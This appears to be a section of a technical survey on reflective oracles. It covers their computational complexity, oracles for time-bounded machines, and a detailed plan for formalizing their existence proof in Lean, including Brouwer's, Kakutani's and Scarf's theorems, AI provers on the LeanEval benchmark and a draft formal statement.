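Letting the oracle be wrong about some queries may not make it easier to compute. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that generalized circuits remain PPAD-hard, for some constant error, even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos cite a manuscript, generated with an OpenAI model, that contains a claimed proof of one version of the conjecture, but they know of no independent verification. If the conjecture is true, the same hardness applies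 to oracles that may be wrong about a small constant fraction of the queries, since each gate can be imitated with one query. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos also show that generalized circuits can't remain PPAD-hard when more than 1/5 of the gates may fail, unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Restricting the machines to simple ones may not help either. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) shows that with two actions, finding an equilibrium to exponentially small error is PPAD-complete. The machines corresponding to these games only count answers, and an oracle with error ε gives an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than 2ε, so finding an oracle to exponentially small error is PPAD-hard even for these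 machines. Finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete with three actions, but its hardness with two remains open.

For finite query sets, finding some reflective table may be easier than deciding whether a good one exists, judging by results on equilibria in games. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists many properties, including Pareto optimality, for which deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium with that property is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

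### Oracles for short-running machines

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, instead limits how long the machines may run. Restricting the oracle to machines whose running time is polynomial in their input n isn't enough, because it would still have to be correct about arbitrarily long computations. Suppose E(n) simulates some program for n steps and, if the program hasn't halted, asks the oracle about E(2ⁿ) and repeats the answer. Each E(n) is fast, since writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only about n steps, but a chain of these calls reaches the end of any program that halts.

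The post therefore does not allow a machine to query the oracle about machines with a larger time bound than its own. For a fixed bound C, only finitely many queries are short enough to write down, and the post concludes that an equilibrium exists and the oracle is computable.

Such an oracle is still powerful. To find out whether a formula with n yes/no variables has a solution, a machine can query the oracle about a second machine that tries a random assignment. If there is a solution, the second machine succeeds with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, so a single query at threshold 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ gives the answer. The post also argues that the oracle can replace long running time when a computation needs little memory. Each machine simulates a few steps of the computation, writes the memory contents into a query about the next machine, and outputs the oracle's answer. The last machine halts without calling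 the oracle, so the oracle must be right about that machine, then about the one before it, and so on back to the first.

A commenter found the proof of this second result unclear and objected that the existence proof did not seem rigorous, though they expected it to work. The discussion shows no reply to this objection. Another commenter asked for formal definitions and theorems. A later post, *bounded oracle induction*, defines the oracle more precisely and uses it to rebuild logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its companion, *Oracle Induction Proofs*, calculates how large a time bound the construction needs, but neither proves that the oracle exists.

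The argument for finite sets fills the gap. For a fixed C, let R be the set of all queries of length at most C about machines that always halt within C steps with output 0 or 1, whatever the coin flips and answers. We set all other answers to 0. In C steps, a machine can't write a query longer than C or make more than C calls, so the output probability of each machine queried in R is a polynomial with rational coefficients in the answers for R. The cut-off map then has a fixed point, and Tarski's method can compute one exactly. To cover every time bound with a single oracle, we can label each query with its bound and solve for the bounds in increasing order, keeping the earlier answers fixed. This oracle has a computable name. The usual contradiction doesn't arise, because a machine that computed the oracle's answer about itself would exceed its own time bound.

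The first commenter also asked for an upper limit on the oracle's power. A bound of C allows at most exponentially many queries, and known algorithms solve systems of polynomial inequalities using memory polynomial in the size of the system. At least one such oracle can therefore be approximated in memory exponential in C.

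## Checking the proof by machine: topology and fixed-point theorems

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. Hales (2014) explains in *Developments in Formal Proofs* that the proof assistant HOL Light keeps all its axioms and rules of inference in a core of about 400 lines, and that no other part of the program can create a theorem. A reader who trusts the core can therefore accept a long proof without trusting its author.

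Fallenstein and colleagues, Leike and colleagues, and Wyeth and colleagues all give their existence proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof assistant would have caught several of the slips described earlier, including the induction in Appendix B and Corollary 7 of Leike and colleagues as printed. But it cannot check whether a definition expresses what its author meant, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement. If a definition of a reflective oracle mistakenly used P(M = 1) > p + 1 instead of P(M = 1) > p, and contained a similar mistake in the other condition, neither condition would ever apply, and the assistant would accept a trivial existence proof.

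### What the two routes need

Appendix B of the 2015 paper applies the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem to a compact product of intervals in a locally convex space. The truncation proof needs only Brouwer's theorem on finite-dimensional cubes and the existence of convergent subsequences in a countable product.

Lean's library Mathlib already covers most of the general topology. It has Tychonoff's theorem for arbitrary products and a definition of locally convex spaces. It also has the theorem that every sequence in a compact space has a convergent subsequence if each point has a countable base of neighbourhoods. A countable product of intervals meets this condition. Wyeth had to supply a similar countability argument for Appendix B, and Lean would reject a proof without it.

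Closed graphs need no new theory either, because Mathlib can already express that a subset of a product space is closed. The main gap is therefore the fixed-point theorems.

### Brouwer's theorem in proof assistants

Isabelle's analysis library includes *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, Robert Himmelmann's translation of a HOL Light proof by John Harrison, so a truncation proof in Isabelle could start from there. According to the notes on *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* in LeanEval, a public benchmark of theorems for AI systems to prove in Lean, there is also a proof in Coq, now called Rocq. Mizar's library has at least the two-dimensional case, which appears as a theorem about discs in the plane in TPTP, a collection of test problems for automated provers. Mizar's library also has Sperner's lemma, the combinatorial basis of many proofs of Brouwer's theorem, which Pąk formalized in *Sperner's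 Lemma* (2010).

Lean has several proofs of Brouwer's theorem, but in June 2026 none of them was in Mathlib. LeanEval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* reported that month that Mathlib contained part of Sperner's lemma and that pull request 36770, a proposed change to the library, would add Brouwer's theorem. If that change has since been merged, the truncation proof can use Mathlib's version. Otherwise it has to import a proof from elsewhere.

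Importing a proof can be difficult. Brendan Seamas Murphy had proved Brouwer's theorem in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, using homology groups of spheres. In July 2024, metakuntyyy proposed moving the proof to Lean 4 (*Brouwer's theorem*, 2024), but the old code no longer compiled with the last Lean 3 version of Mathlib. It also contained about ten thousand lines copied from another project, and Mathlib had since reorganised its homological algebra. Two Mathlib contributors recommended using the old proof as a detailed plan for a new one.

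### From Scarf's theorem to Brouwer's

*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, July 2026) gives a Lean 4 proof that avoids homology. The proof starts from Nikolai Ivanov's version of a theorem by Herbert Scarf about finite sets.

Let f be a continuous map from a simplex to itself. Take the grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l, and colour each grid point x with some i for which f(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ. Such an i exists because the coordinates of x and those of f(x) each add up to 1, so they can't all decrease. Scarf's theorem then gives a small cluster of grid points with suitable colours, and these clusters shrink towards a fixed point as the grid becomes finer.

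The definition of the clusters uses one ordering of the grid points for each colour i, by the size of their i-th coordinate, with a rule for ties. A set σ of grid points is dominant for a set C of colours if, for every grid point y, there is a colour in C whose ordering puts y at or below all the points of σ. The pair (σ, C) is a room if σ and C have the same number of members, and a door if C has one more. The doors of a room come from removing a point from σ or adding a colour to C. A door with no points belongs to exactly one room, and every other door belongs to exactly two.

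A room is colourful if the colours of its points are exactly the colours in C. To show that one exists, fix a colour i and consider the doors whose points have every colour in C except i. Count each such door once for each room it belongs to. Exactly one of these doors has no points, and it belongs to one room. Each of the others belongs to two, so the total is odd. A colourful room has exactly one such door, and any other room has either none or two. The number of colourful rooms is therefore odd, so there is at least one.

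The machine D, which asks about itself twice, gives a one-dimensional example. Its answer probability x is a fixed point of the map x + P(D = 1) − 1/2, which equals x + 1/2 − x². Each point of the simplex can be written as (x, 1 − x). Most rooms are pairs of neighbouring grid points with both colours in C. The other two rooms are the endpoint x = 1 with only colour 1 in C and the endpoint x = 0 with only colour 2 in C. A grid point has colour 1 if the map doesn't lower x, which holds up to x = 1/√2, and colour 2 above that.

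| Grid spacing | The only colourful room |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| 1/100 | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| 1/1000 | 0.707 and 0.708 |

The corresponding map for the truth-teller T is 2x − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1. On the grid with spacing 1/10 it has three colourful rooms, one at or next to each of the consistent values 0, 1/2 and 1.

For a simplex with n coordinates, Lyu and Li prove two bounds on every room. Any two points in the room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate, and the coordinates for colours outside C are below (n + 1)/l. They then take a colourful room for each l. Only finitely many sets C are possible, so some subsequence has the same C throughout, and a further subsequence converges to a point z. In the limit, zᵢ = 0 for every i outside C, and f(z)ᵢ ≥ zᵢ for every i in C. Since the coordinates of z and of f(z) each add up to 1, f(z) equals z.

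Lyu (2025) called this a constructive proof when announcing an early version in *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*. The finite part is constructive, since a program can find a colourful room by checking every room. But no program can, in general, find an exact fixed point in two or more dimensions, so the limit is not constructive.

The finite part is useful without the limit, because any point x of a colourful room on a fine grid is close to f(x). For a colour i in C, some nearby point y has f(y)ᵢ ≥ yᵢ, so by continuity f(x)ᵢ can't be much below xᵢ. For a colour i outside C, xᵢ is close to 0, so it can't fall by much. The coordinates always sum to 1, so if none falls by much, none can rise by much. A formalization of the search's finite chains could therefore use colourful rooms directly and skip the exact theorem.

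### From one simplex to a cube

The truncation proof needs Brouwer's theorem on a cube, which is a product of two-coordinate simplices. Lyu and Li prove the theorem for any finite product of simplices by placing the product inside one larger simplex. For example, with two queries, the answer probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 correspond to the pairs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Halving every entry gives the point (0.35, 0.15, 0.1, 0.4) in a four-coordinate simplex.

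Dividing each pair by its sum takes us back to the product, except at points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where the second pair adds up to 0. Lyu and Li therefore move such points towards the centre of the large simplex before dividing, far enough to make every sum positive. Points that came from the product already have the right sums, so they are not moved, and the division returns them to their original positions. Given a continuous map f from the product to itself, we apply Brouwer's theorem to the map that goes from the large simplex to the product, applies f and returns to the simplex. Mapping the resulting fixed point to the product gives a fixed point of f.

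The last file proves Nash's theorem. For each action a of each player, the proof computes the gain from always playing a instead of the current mixed strategy, counting losses as 0. It adds this gain to the probability of a, then divides by the new total. For example, if a player chooses each of two actions half the time and would gain 0.1 by always choosing the first, the first action's new probability is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. No action has a positive gain there, so the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. If some action did have a positive gain, the total would exceed 1, and the division would lower the probability of any action in use that has no gain, which is impossible at a fixed point. At least one action in use always has no gain, because a player's current payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions in use.

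The final theorem covers every finite game with real payoffs, so it supplies the equilibrium that Fallenstein and colleagues need for Theorem 5.1.

The code is public and has 4,768 lines, of which 2,600 prove Scarf's theorem. Lyu and Li provide a frozen version for the paper and a separate repository for further development. The frozen version uses Lean 4.22.0, while *Lean Eval*, the code repository for the LeanEval benchmark, supported versions 4.35.0 and 4.36.0-rc2 in August 2026. A project based on a recent Mathlib would probably have to update the code before using it. This should be easier than porting the Lean 3 proof, since the code is shorter and more than half of it concerns finite sets and orderings.

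### AI proofs of Kakutani's and Schauder's theorems

LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* shows that by 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover had proved the Brouwer, Kakutani, Schauder and Nash theorems in Lean. Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's from Euclidean space to Banach spaces, which are complete normed spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions. Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover, Harmonic's Aristotle and an unnamed "Stealth Model" also proved Schauder's theorem between 26 May and 1 June. All four systems had proved Nash's theorem by 2 June, according to LeanEval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*.

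Each LeanEval problem has a fixed statement with a placeholder where the proof should be, and a checking program decides whether a submission proves it. Solutions must be correct but need not be readable or reusable, so an accepted proof may need considerable rewriting before Mathlib could include it.

The Kakutani statement in the list of problems for Lean concerns a set-valued map on a compact convex set K, but requires upper hemicontinuity on the whole Euclidean space. The boxes in the finite oracle proof depend on answer probabilities, so the map is defined only on the cube. We can extend it to the whole space by replacing every negative coordinate with 0 and every coordinate above 1 with 1, then applying the map. This doesn't change the map on the cube, so the resulting fixed point is also a fixed point of the original map. We also have to derive upper hemicontinuity from the closed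 graph, which is possible because the cube is compact.

In June 2026, Mathlib had neither Kakutani's nor Schauder's theorem. Both follow immediately from the general Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, so Mathlib can't have had that either. The table compares what the two proofs require.

| Ingredient | Appendix B | Truncation proof | Status in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness of a countable product | needed | needed | in Mathlib |
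| Convergent subsequences in that product | needed | needed | in Mathlib |
| Locally convex spaces | needed for the general theorem | not needed | in Mathlib |
| Closed graph of a set-valued map | needed | not needed | short definition using Mathlib |
| Brouwer's theorem on cubes | used to prove Kakutani's theorem | needed | proved elsewhere, by Lyu and Li and by AI systems; proposed for Mathlib in June 2026 |
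| Kakutani's theorem | used to prove the next theorem | not needed | proved elsewhere, by Seed Prover |
| Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem | needed for a countable product | not needed | missing from Mathlib in June 2026 |
| Continuity of the smoothed map | not needed | needed | new but routine |

### From finite cubes to a countable product

Appendix B needs the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem only for a countable product of intervals. That case follows from Kakutani's theorem by a shorter argument than Glicksberg's, which doesn't use neighbourhoods or approximate fixed points.

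Let φ be a set-valued map on the Hilbert cube with nonempty convex values and a closed graph. For each k, turn a point x of [0, 1]ᵏ into an infinite table by adding zeros after its k entries. Apply φ to this table, and let ψₖ(x) be the set of results, keeping only the first k entries of each. This set is nonempty, and it is convex because removing entries preserves averages.

Kakutani's theorem also requires ψₖ to have a closed graph. Suppose xₙ converges to x, yₙ lies in ψₖ(xₙ), and yₙ converges to y. Each yₙ consists of the first k entries of some uₙ in the set that φ assigns to the extended xₙ. The Hilbert cube is compact, so a subsequence of the uₙ converges to some table u. Since φ has a closed graph, u lies in the set that φ assigns to the extended x. The first k entries of u are y, so y lies in ψₖ(x).

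For each k, Kakutani's theorem gives a point of [0, 1]ᵏ that lies in its own set. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be that point extended by zeros. Then some u⁽ᵏ⁾ in φ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) has the same first k entries as x⁽ᵏ⁾. By compactness, a subsequence of the x⁽ᵏ⁾ converges to a table x. The corresponding u⁽ᵏ⁾ also converge to x, because any given entry is the same in x⁽ᵏ⁾ and u⁽ᵏ⁾ once k is large enough. Since φ has a closed graph, x lies in φ(x).

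The new lemmas for Lean are that ψₖ has a closed graph and that the two sequences have the same limit, along with some conversions between finite and infinite tables. For machines with several output symbols, some factors of the product are simplices instead of intervals. The argument still works if we choose one point in each simplex, such as a corner, and use it in place of zero.

### Smoothing the one-step rules

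The same idea gives a proof that Appendix B's fixed point exists using Brouwer's theorem alone, without set-valued maps or truncated runs. This proof combines the one-step rules for eval with the slope from the truncation proof.

List all the coordinates query(M, p) and eval(M) in a single sequence. At level k, keep the first k coordinates and set the others to 0. Compute each new eval(M) by the one-step rules, using 1/2 for a machine that halts with an output other than 0 or 1. For each new query(M, p), use

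1/2 + k · (eval(M) − p) / 2,

cut off at 0 and 1. This is a continuous map from [0, 1]ᵏ to itself, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point.

We then take a subsequence of levels along which every coordinate converges. Each rule for eval involves at most three old coordinates, which are all on the list at late levels, so the equations also hold in the limit. The conditions on query hold in the limit for the same reason as in the truncation proof, with eval(M) in place of q(M). The limit is therefore a fixed point of the set-valued map in Appendix B.

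The machine W, which repeats its query until the answer is 0, shows how this differs from truncation. Write x for query(W, 1/2) and e for eval(W). The one-step rule gives (1 − x) · (1 − e) = 0. If x were below 1, e would be 1, but at every level from 2 on, the slope would then make x equal to 1, a contradiction. So x is exactly 1 at each of these levels where the relevant coordinates are on the list, and e can be any value from 1/2 + 1/k to 1. With truncated runs, x reached 1 only in the limit, and the cutoff was always 1/2. Here the limit of e can be any number from 1/2 to 1, as in Appendix B.

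Schauder's theorem would also work. If we multiply the i-th coordinate by 2⁻ⁱ, the Hilbert cube becomes a compact convex subset of the Banach space of square-summable sequences. For each k, we can apply Schauder's theorem to the smoothed map on all coordinates at once, and let k grow. Since Brouwer's theorem suffices, this is worth doing only if Schauder's theorem is easier to import.

When there are several symbols, we can write each query coordinate as a point (x, 1 − x) of a two-coordinate simplex. The space at level k is then a finite product of simplices of different sizes, and Lyu and Li's theorem covers such products directly.

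Of the routes considered here, smoothing the one-step rules seems the easiest to formalize. The new topological work is to list the coordinates, prove that the smoothed map is continuous and check the limit. The continuity proof should resemble the one for Nash's theorem, which also combines sums, products and a maximum. Lyu and Li's file for Nash's theorem has 584 lines, including the definition of a game, so a few hundred lines is a reasonable estimate for this part. The estimate excludes the definition of an oracle machine and the proof that eval lies between the required bounds.

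AI systems could probably write this part too. By September 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had solved 264 of the LeanEval problems. According to LeanEval, the solved problems include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and de Branges's theorem, both of which have much longer proofs than the limit argument above.

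## Checking the proof by machine: oracle machines and probability

The smoothed one-step rules and a limit give a table of numbers, query and eval. To reach a theorem about reflective oracles, a formal proof must also define a machine and its probability of producing an output. It can define both without Turing machines or measure theory.

### Four kinds of step

As in Appendix B of the 2015 paper, a state includes the contents of the machine's tapes, and all that matters about it is what happens in the next step. A formal version can therefore start with any countable set S of states and a step rule that gives each state one of four outcomes:

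- halt with an output;
- move to another state;
- flip a coin and move to one of two states;
- ask the oracle about a state m at a threshold p, and move to one of two states depending on the answer.

A machine is then just a starting state. The step rule doesn't have to be computable, so calls to a fixed deterministic oracle need no extra outcome.

The liar needs three states, L, h₀ and h₁, where h₀ halts with output 0 and h₁ halts with output 1. L queries the oracle about (L, 1/2), then moves to h₁ if the answer is 0 and to h₀ if it is 1. Swapping the two destinations gives the truth-teller T. The machine W moves to h₁ if the answer is 0 and back to W if it is 1. These examples don't need Kleene's recursion theorem, because the step rule can name L in L's own query.

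### The chance of an output as a finite sum

Fix an oracle O, and let aₙ(s) be the chance that a machine starting in state s outputs 1 within n steps. We can define these numbers by recursion on n, without first defining a random run. Let a₀(s) = 0 for every s. Then aₙ₊₁(s) depends on the first step:

| First step from s | aₙ₊₁(s) |
|---|---|
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with any other output | 0 |
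| Moves to t | aₙ(t) |
| Flips a coin, leading to t with probability r and to u otherwise | r · aₙ(t) + (1 − r) · aₙ(u) |
| Asks about (m, p), leading to t on answer 0 and to u on answer 1 | (1 − x) · aₙ(t) + x · aₙ(u), where x = O(m, p) |

The numbers bₙ(s) for output 0 follow the same rules with the two outputs swapped. If we expand the recursion, aₙ(s) is a finite sum with one term for each path that reaches output 1 within n steps. Each term is the product of the probabilities along its path.

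The machine D queries the oracle about itself twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1, so it can stop early if the first answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then a₁(D) = 0, a₂(D) = 1 − x and a₃(D) = (1 − x) + x(1 − x) = 1 − x², and the value stays the same after that.

The full probability P(s = 1) is the supremum of the numbers aₙ(s), meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It exists because aₙ(s) never exceeds 1, and it is also their limit because aₙ(s) never decreases as n grows. Both facts follow by induction. For W, aₙ(W) = 1 − xⁿ⁻¹ for n ≥ 1, so the supremum is 1 when x < 1 and 0 when x = 1. Each aₙ(W) is a continuous function of x, but the supremum is discontinuous at x = 1.

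The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't even need the supremum, because P(s = 1) > p exactly when aₙ(s) > p for some n. The two conditions become:

- if aₙ(m) > p for some n, then O(m, p) = 1;
- if bₙ(m) > 1 − p for some n, then O(m, p) = 0.

### A formal statement

In Lean's notation, the theorem and all the definitions it needs could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

inductive Step (S : Type) where
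  | halt (output : ℕ)
  | move (next : S)
  | flip (r : unitInterval) (heads tails : S)
  | ask (about : S) (p : ℚ) (ifZero ifOne : S)

abbrev Oracle (S : Type) := S → ℚ → unitInterval

noncomputable def within {S : Type} (step : S → Step S)
    (O : Oracle S) (b : ℕ) : ℕ → S → ℝ
  | 0, _ => 0
  | n + 1, s =>
    match step s with
    | .halt c => if c = b then 1 else 0
    | .move t => within step O b n t
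    | .flip r t u =>
        (r : ℝ) * within step O b n t
          + (1 - (r : ℝ)) * within step O b n u
    | .ask m p t u =>
        (1 - (O m p : ℝ)) * within step O b n t
          + (O m p : ℝ) * within step O b n u

def Reflective {S : Type} (step : S → Step S)
    (O : Oracle S) : Prop :=
  ∀ (m : S) (p : ℚ),
    ((∃ n, (p : ℝ) < within step O 1 n m) → O m p = 1) ∧
    ((∃ n, 1 - (p : ℝ) < within step O 0 n m) → O m p = 0)

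theorem exists_reflective {S : Type} [Countable S]
    (step : S → Step S) :
    ∃ O : Oracle S, Reflective step O := by
  sorry
```

Here `unitInterval` is the interval [0, 1], and `within step O b n s` is the chance of outputting b within n steps, starting from s. This chance is aₙ(s) for b = 1 and bₙ(s) for b = 0. The word `sorry` marks where the proof goes.

The statement allows thresholds outside [0, 1], which means it needs one fewer condition and does no harm. The oracle must answer 1 at every negative threshold and 0 at every threshold above 1. As before, S has to be countable only so that the proof can use sequences.

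To prove the theorem, we need one lemma besides the fixed point: if eval satisfies the one-step rules, then aₙ(s) ≤ eval(s) ≤ 1 − bₙ(s) for all n and s. The earlier induction proves this, and a formal version should take at most about a hundred lines.

 

For a step reflective oracle, the definition would also require that each m has a number q such that aₙ(m) ≤ q ≤ 1 − bₙ(m) for every n, and the oracle's answer is 1 at thresholds below q and 0 at thresholds above it. Taking q = eval(m) meets this requirement.

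### What the checker confirms

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several ways to check that a proof is valid, each stricter than the last. A mark in the editor shows that Lean's core has accepted the proof, but the proof may still rely on an unfinished lemma. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms.

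One of those three is a form of the axiom of choice. Lean's libraries also use it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false, so its presence in the list wouldn't show that the existence of reflective oracles depends on the set-theoretic axiom of choice.

The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends this check for high-risk cases and classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A reader can run comparator on an AI-written proof and concentrate on the definitions and statement above.

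One way to test the definitions is to prove small theorems about known examples. Every reflective oracle should give O(L, 1/2) = 1/2, O(W, 1/2) = 1 and O(D, 1/2) = 1/√2. If `within` swapped the two branches of an oracle call, L would behave like the truth-teller, and the theorem about L would be false because 0 and 1 would also be consistent answers.

A useful definition can also have a misleading name. In *Oracle Computability Theory*, a discussion among Lean users, Park (2026) pointed out that Mathlib's "Turing degrees" are not the standard ones. Mathlib compares partial functions, which may have no value at some inputs, while the standard definition compares total functions. Other contributors wanted to keep the general definition and either rename it or add a version for total functions. Every theorem about the existing definition is still valid, but a reader who assumes the usual meaning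 could misunderstand what the theorem says.

### Choices in the definitions

The published versions describe machines in slightly different ways, and a formal statement has to settle each difference.

| Choice | Fallenstein and colleagues | Wyeth and colleagues | Statement above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | eval can take any value | same as not halting | counts towards neither 0 nor 1 |
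| Coins | any rational bias | an infinite tape of random bits | any bias in [0, 1] |
| Input | none | a string, included in the query | part of the starting state |

The treatment of invalid outputs matters most when there are more than two symbols, where one published bound is ambiguous. With two symbols, all three versions put the same conditions on the oracle.

Running times depend on which coins a machine can flip. With fair bits, a machine can simulate a coin of bias 1/3 by reading two bits, choosing heads for 00 and tails for 01 or 10, and trying again after 11. After k rounds, the chance that it has chosen heads is (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)/3. This tends to 1/3, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that the machine will finish. The full output probabilities are the same as with a biased coin, although the values of aₙ differ.

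We need no extra definition for inputs. Wyeth and colleagues ask about a machine T with input x, and we can instead ask about the state in which T is about to start with x on its tape.

The inequalities in the hypotheses must be strict. If the first condition required the answer 1 whenever P(M = 1) ≥ p, then for the liar, x = 1/2 would require x = 1. The other values of x would fail as before, so the theorem would be false. Fallenstein and colleagues also explain the oracle's answers with weak inequalities. For a machine that always halts, an answer of 1 means that P(M = 1) is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p. These statements follow from the strict conditions by contraposition. For example, if the oracle has any chance of answering 1, then P(M = 1) can't be below p.

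Repeated calls are independent because `within` multiplies by a new factor at every call. To make the oracle repeat its earlier answers, we would have to record them in the recursion. The two answers D receives would then always agree, so P(D = 1) would be 1 − x instead of 1 − x², and the consistent answer would be 1/2 instead of 1/√2. The test theorem for D would detect this difference.

### When the states are programs

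The theorem applies to Turing machines if we take S to be the set of all their configurations, each consisting of a program, its current position and its tapes. Mathlib has models of Turing machines and recursive functions, but Morrison notes in *General recursive equals Turing computable* that no theorem in Mathlib links the two, and that the step from Turing machines to recursive functions is missing. Seed Prover and Aristotle both proved the equivalence on 22 June 2026, and a system called Tau did so on 1 July. The existence of reflective oracles doesn't depend on this equivalence.

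Another option is to reuse Mathlib's numbered codes for partial recursive functions. Here a state is a triple (e, x, k), where e is a code, x is a number encoding the machine's memory, and k is a time limit. The step rule runs e on x within the limit k. If e finishes, the rule treats the result as an instruction to halt, move, flip a coin or ask the oracle, with new memory contents if needed. If e doesn't finish, the machine moves to (e, x, k + 1). Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* provides the time-limited evaluator and proves that it is primitive recursive, so this step rule is computable.

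Self-reference now requires a theorem, because a program has to contain or reconstruct its own code. The same Mathlib file has Rogers's fixed-point theorem, which is closely related to Kleene's. For any computable transformation f of codes, it gives a code c that computes the same function as f(c). To build the liar, let f send each code e to a program that queries the oracle about machine e at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. The machine with code c then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself.

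### Where measure theory comes in

Probability textbooks usually define P(M = 1) as the probability of the set of runs that output 1. For oracle machines, we can let the whole run be determined by an infinite sequence u₁, u₂, … of independent random numbers, each uniform on [0, 1]. If step i flips a coin with bias r, the coin comes up heads when uᵢ < r. If step i queries the oracle about (m, p), the answer is 1 when uᵢ < O(m, p).

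This definition needs a probability measure on infinite sequences, called an infinite product measure. Kolmogorov had used compactness to construct one for sequences of numbers in an interval. In *Notes on Infinite Product Measure Spaces, I* (1943), Kakutani proved without topology that products exist for any family of probability spaces. He also noted that an earlier attempt by Łomnicki and Ulam to avoid topology contained a mistake.

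The main step is to show that a shrinking sequence of sets, each restricting only finitely many coordinates, has a common point if the sets' probabilities all stay above some ε > 0. Kakutani finds this point one coordinate at a time, choosing each value so that the probabilities of the remaining sections stay above some positive number. A standard extension theorem then gives the measure.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem allows each coordinate to depend on the earlier ones. Its input is a sequence of Markov kernels. A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution to each point, subject to a measurability condition. For each n, one kernel gives the distribution of the next coordinate given the first n. The theorem combines these kernels into a single distribution over infinite trajectories.

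For an oracle machine, the positions are states, and the kernels come directly from the step rule. From the liar's state L, the next state is h₁ with probability 1 − x and h₀ with probability x. Once the machine reaches a halting state, it stays there. Measurability is automatic if we count every subset of the countable set S as measurable.

*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the Lean proof, which is now part of Mathlib. Composing several kernels was a major difficulty because Lean treats (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as different types, although they are interchangeable on paper. Marion therefore uses kernels that take a trajectory up to time a and return a random trajectory up to time b, since these compose without rearranging products.

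| Result | Mathlib | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Finite product measures | yes | yes |
| Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | yes, with a possibly different space at each time | yes, with one space for all times |
| Infinite product measures | yes, for any family of probability spaces | at least for countably many copies of one space, by using constant kernels |

Hölzl's *Finite product measures* covers the finite case in Isabelle. According to Marion, Hölzl also formalized the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem there in 2017. The restriction to a single space doesn't matter for oracle machines, because their states all belong to S. Marion says Rocq has arbitrary products too, which Shinnar and Trager constructed by a different route.

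A formalization that uses random runs should also prove that they give the same probabilities as the recursion. With the sequence u₁, u₂, …, the proof has three steps:

1. Whether a run outputs 1 within n steps depends only on the first n numbers in the sequence.
2. After the first number, the rest of the sequence is independent of it and has the same distribution as the whole. Averaging over the first number therefore gives the recursion for aₙ₊₁, and induction shows that the two definitions agree for every n.
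3. The sets of runs that output 1 within n steps grow with n. The probability of their union is the supremum of their probabilities, which is P(s = 1).

Mathlib's *Infinite product of probability measures* has useful lemmas for this. One shows that the first n coordinates of an infinite product are distributed according to the ordinary finite product. Another helps with the second step by showing that a measure equals the product measure if the two agree on every box that restricts only finitely many coordinates.

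Mathlib's probability library also uses default values. Degenne (2025) explains in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* that some operations on kernels return 0 when their inputs don't meet the required conditions. This makes formulas shorter, because the conditions appear only in the theorems that need them. But someone reading a final statement about random runs has to check that the conditions hold, whereas the recursive definition has no such exceptional cases.

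### Adding limit computability

The formal statement above doesn't give a way to find the oracle. To state that some reflective oracle is limit computable, we also need a computable function that produces the guesses. The states must have number codes, the step rule must be computable, and the coin biases should be rational.

Mathlib's notion of a computable function applies only to types whose elements have suitable number codes. The real numbers can't have such codes because there are uncountably many of them. The function must therefore return approximations, and whole numbers are enough. Its inputs can be a state m, whole numbers a and b that represent the threshold a/(b + 1), and a level k. If it returns g, the guess is g/2ᵏ. The theorem would state that some reflective oracle O satisfies

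g(m, a, b, k)/2ᵏ → O(m, a/(b + 1)) as k → ∞

for every m, a and b. Negative thresholds always have answer 1, so they need no guesses.

A formal proof can simplify the search of Leike and colleagues by removing the backtracking. For each k, it can take the first chain of k partially reflective tables in dictionary order. As k grows, the first table in the chosen chain can only stay the same or move later in the order, because the first k tables of any longer chain also form an acceptable chain. As in the original search, each level has finitely many tables, so the first table eventually stops changing, then the second, and so on. The limit is a reflective oracle.

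Each guess now requires only a search through a finite list. The remaining work is to prove in Lean that this search is computable, including the rational arithmetic for truncated runs. Park found Mathlib inconvenient for some proofs of this kind, because it often hides a program inside the proof that a function is computable. Park's project defines the programs explicitly, so later proofs can use them. Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean's original computability library, replied that Mathlib mostly does this already.

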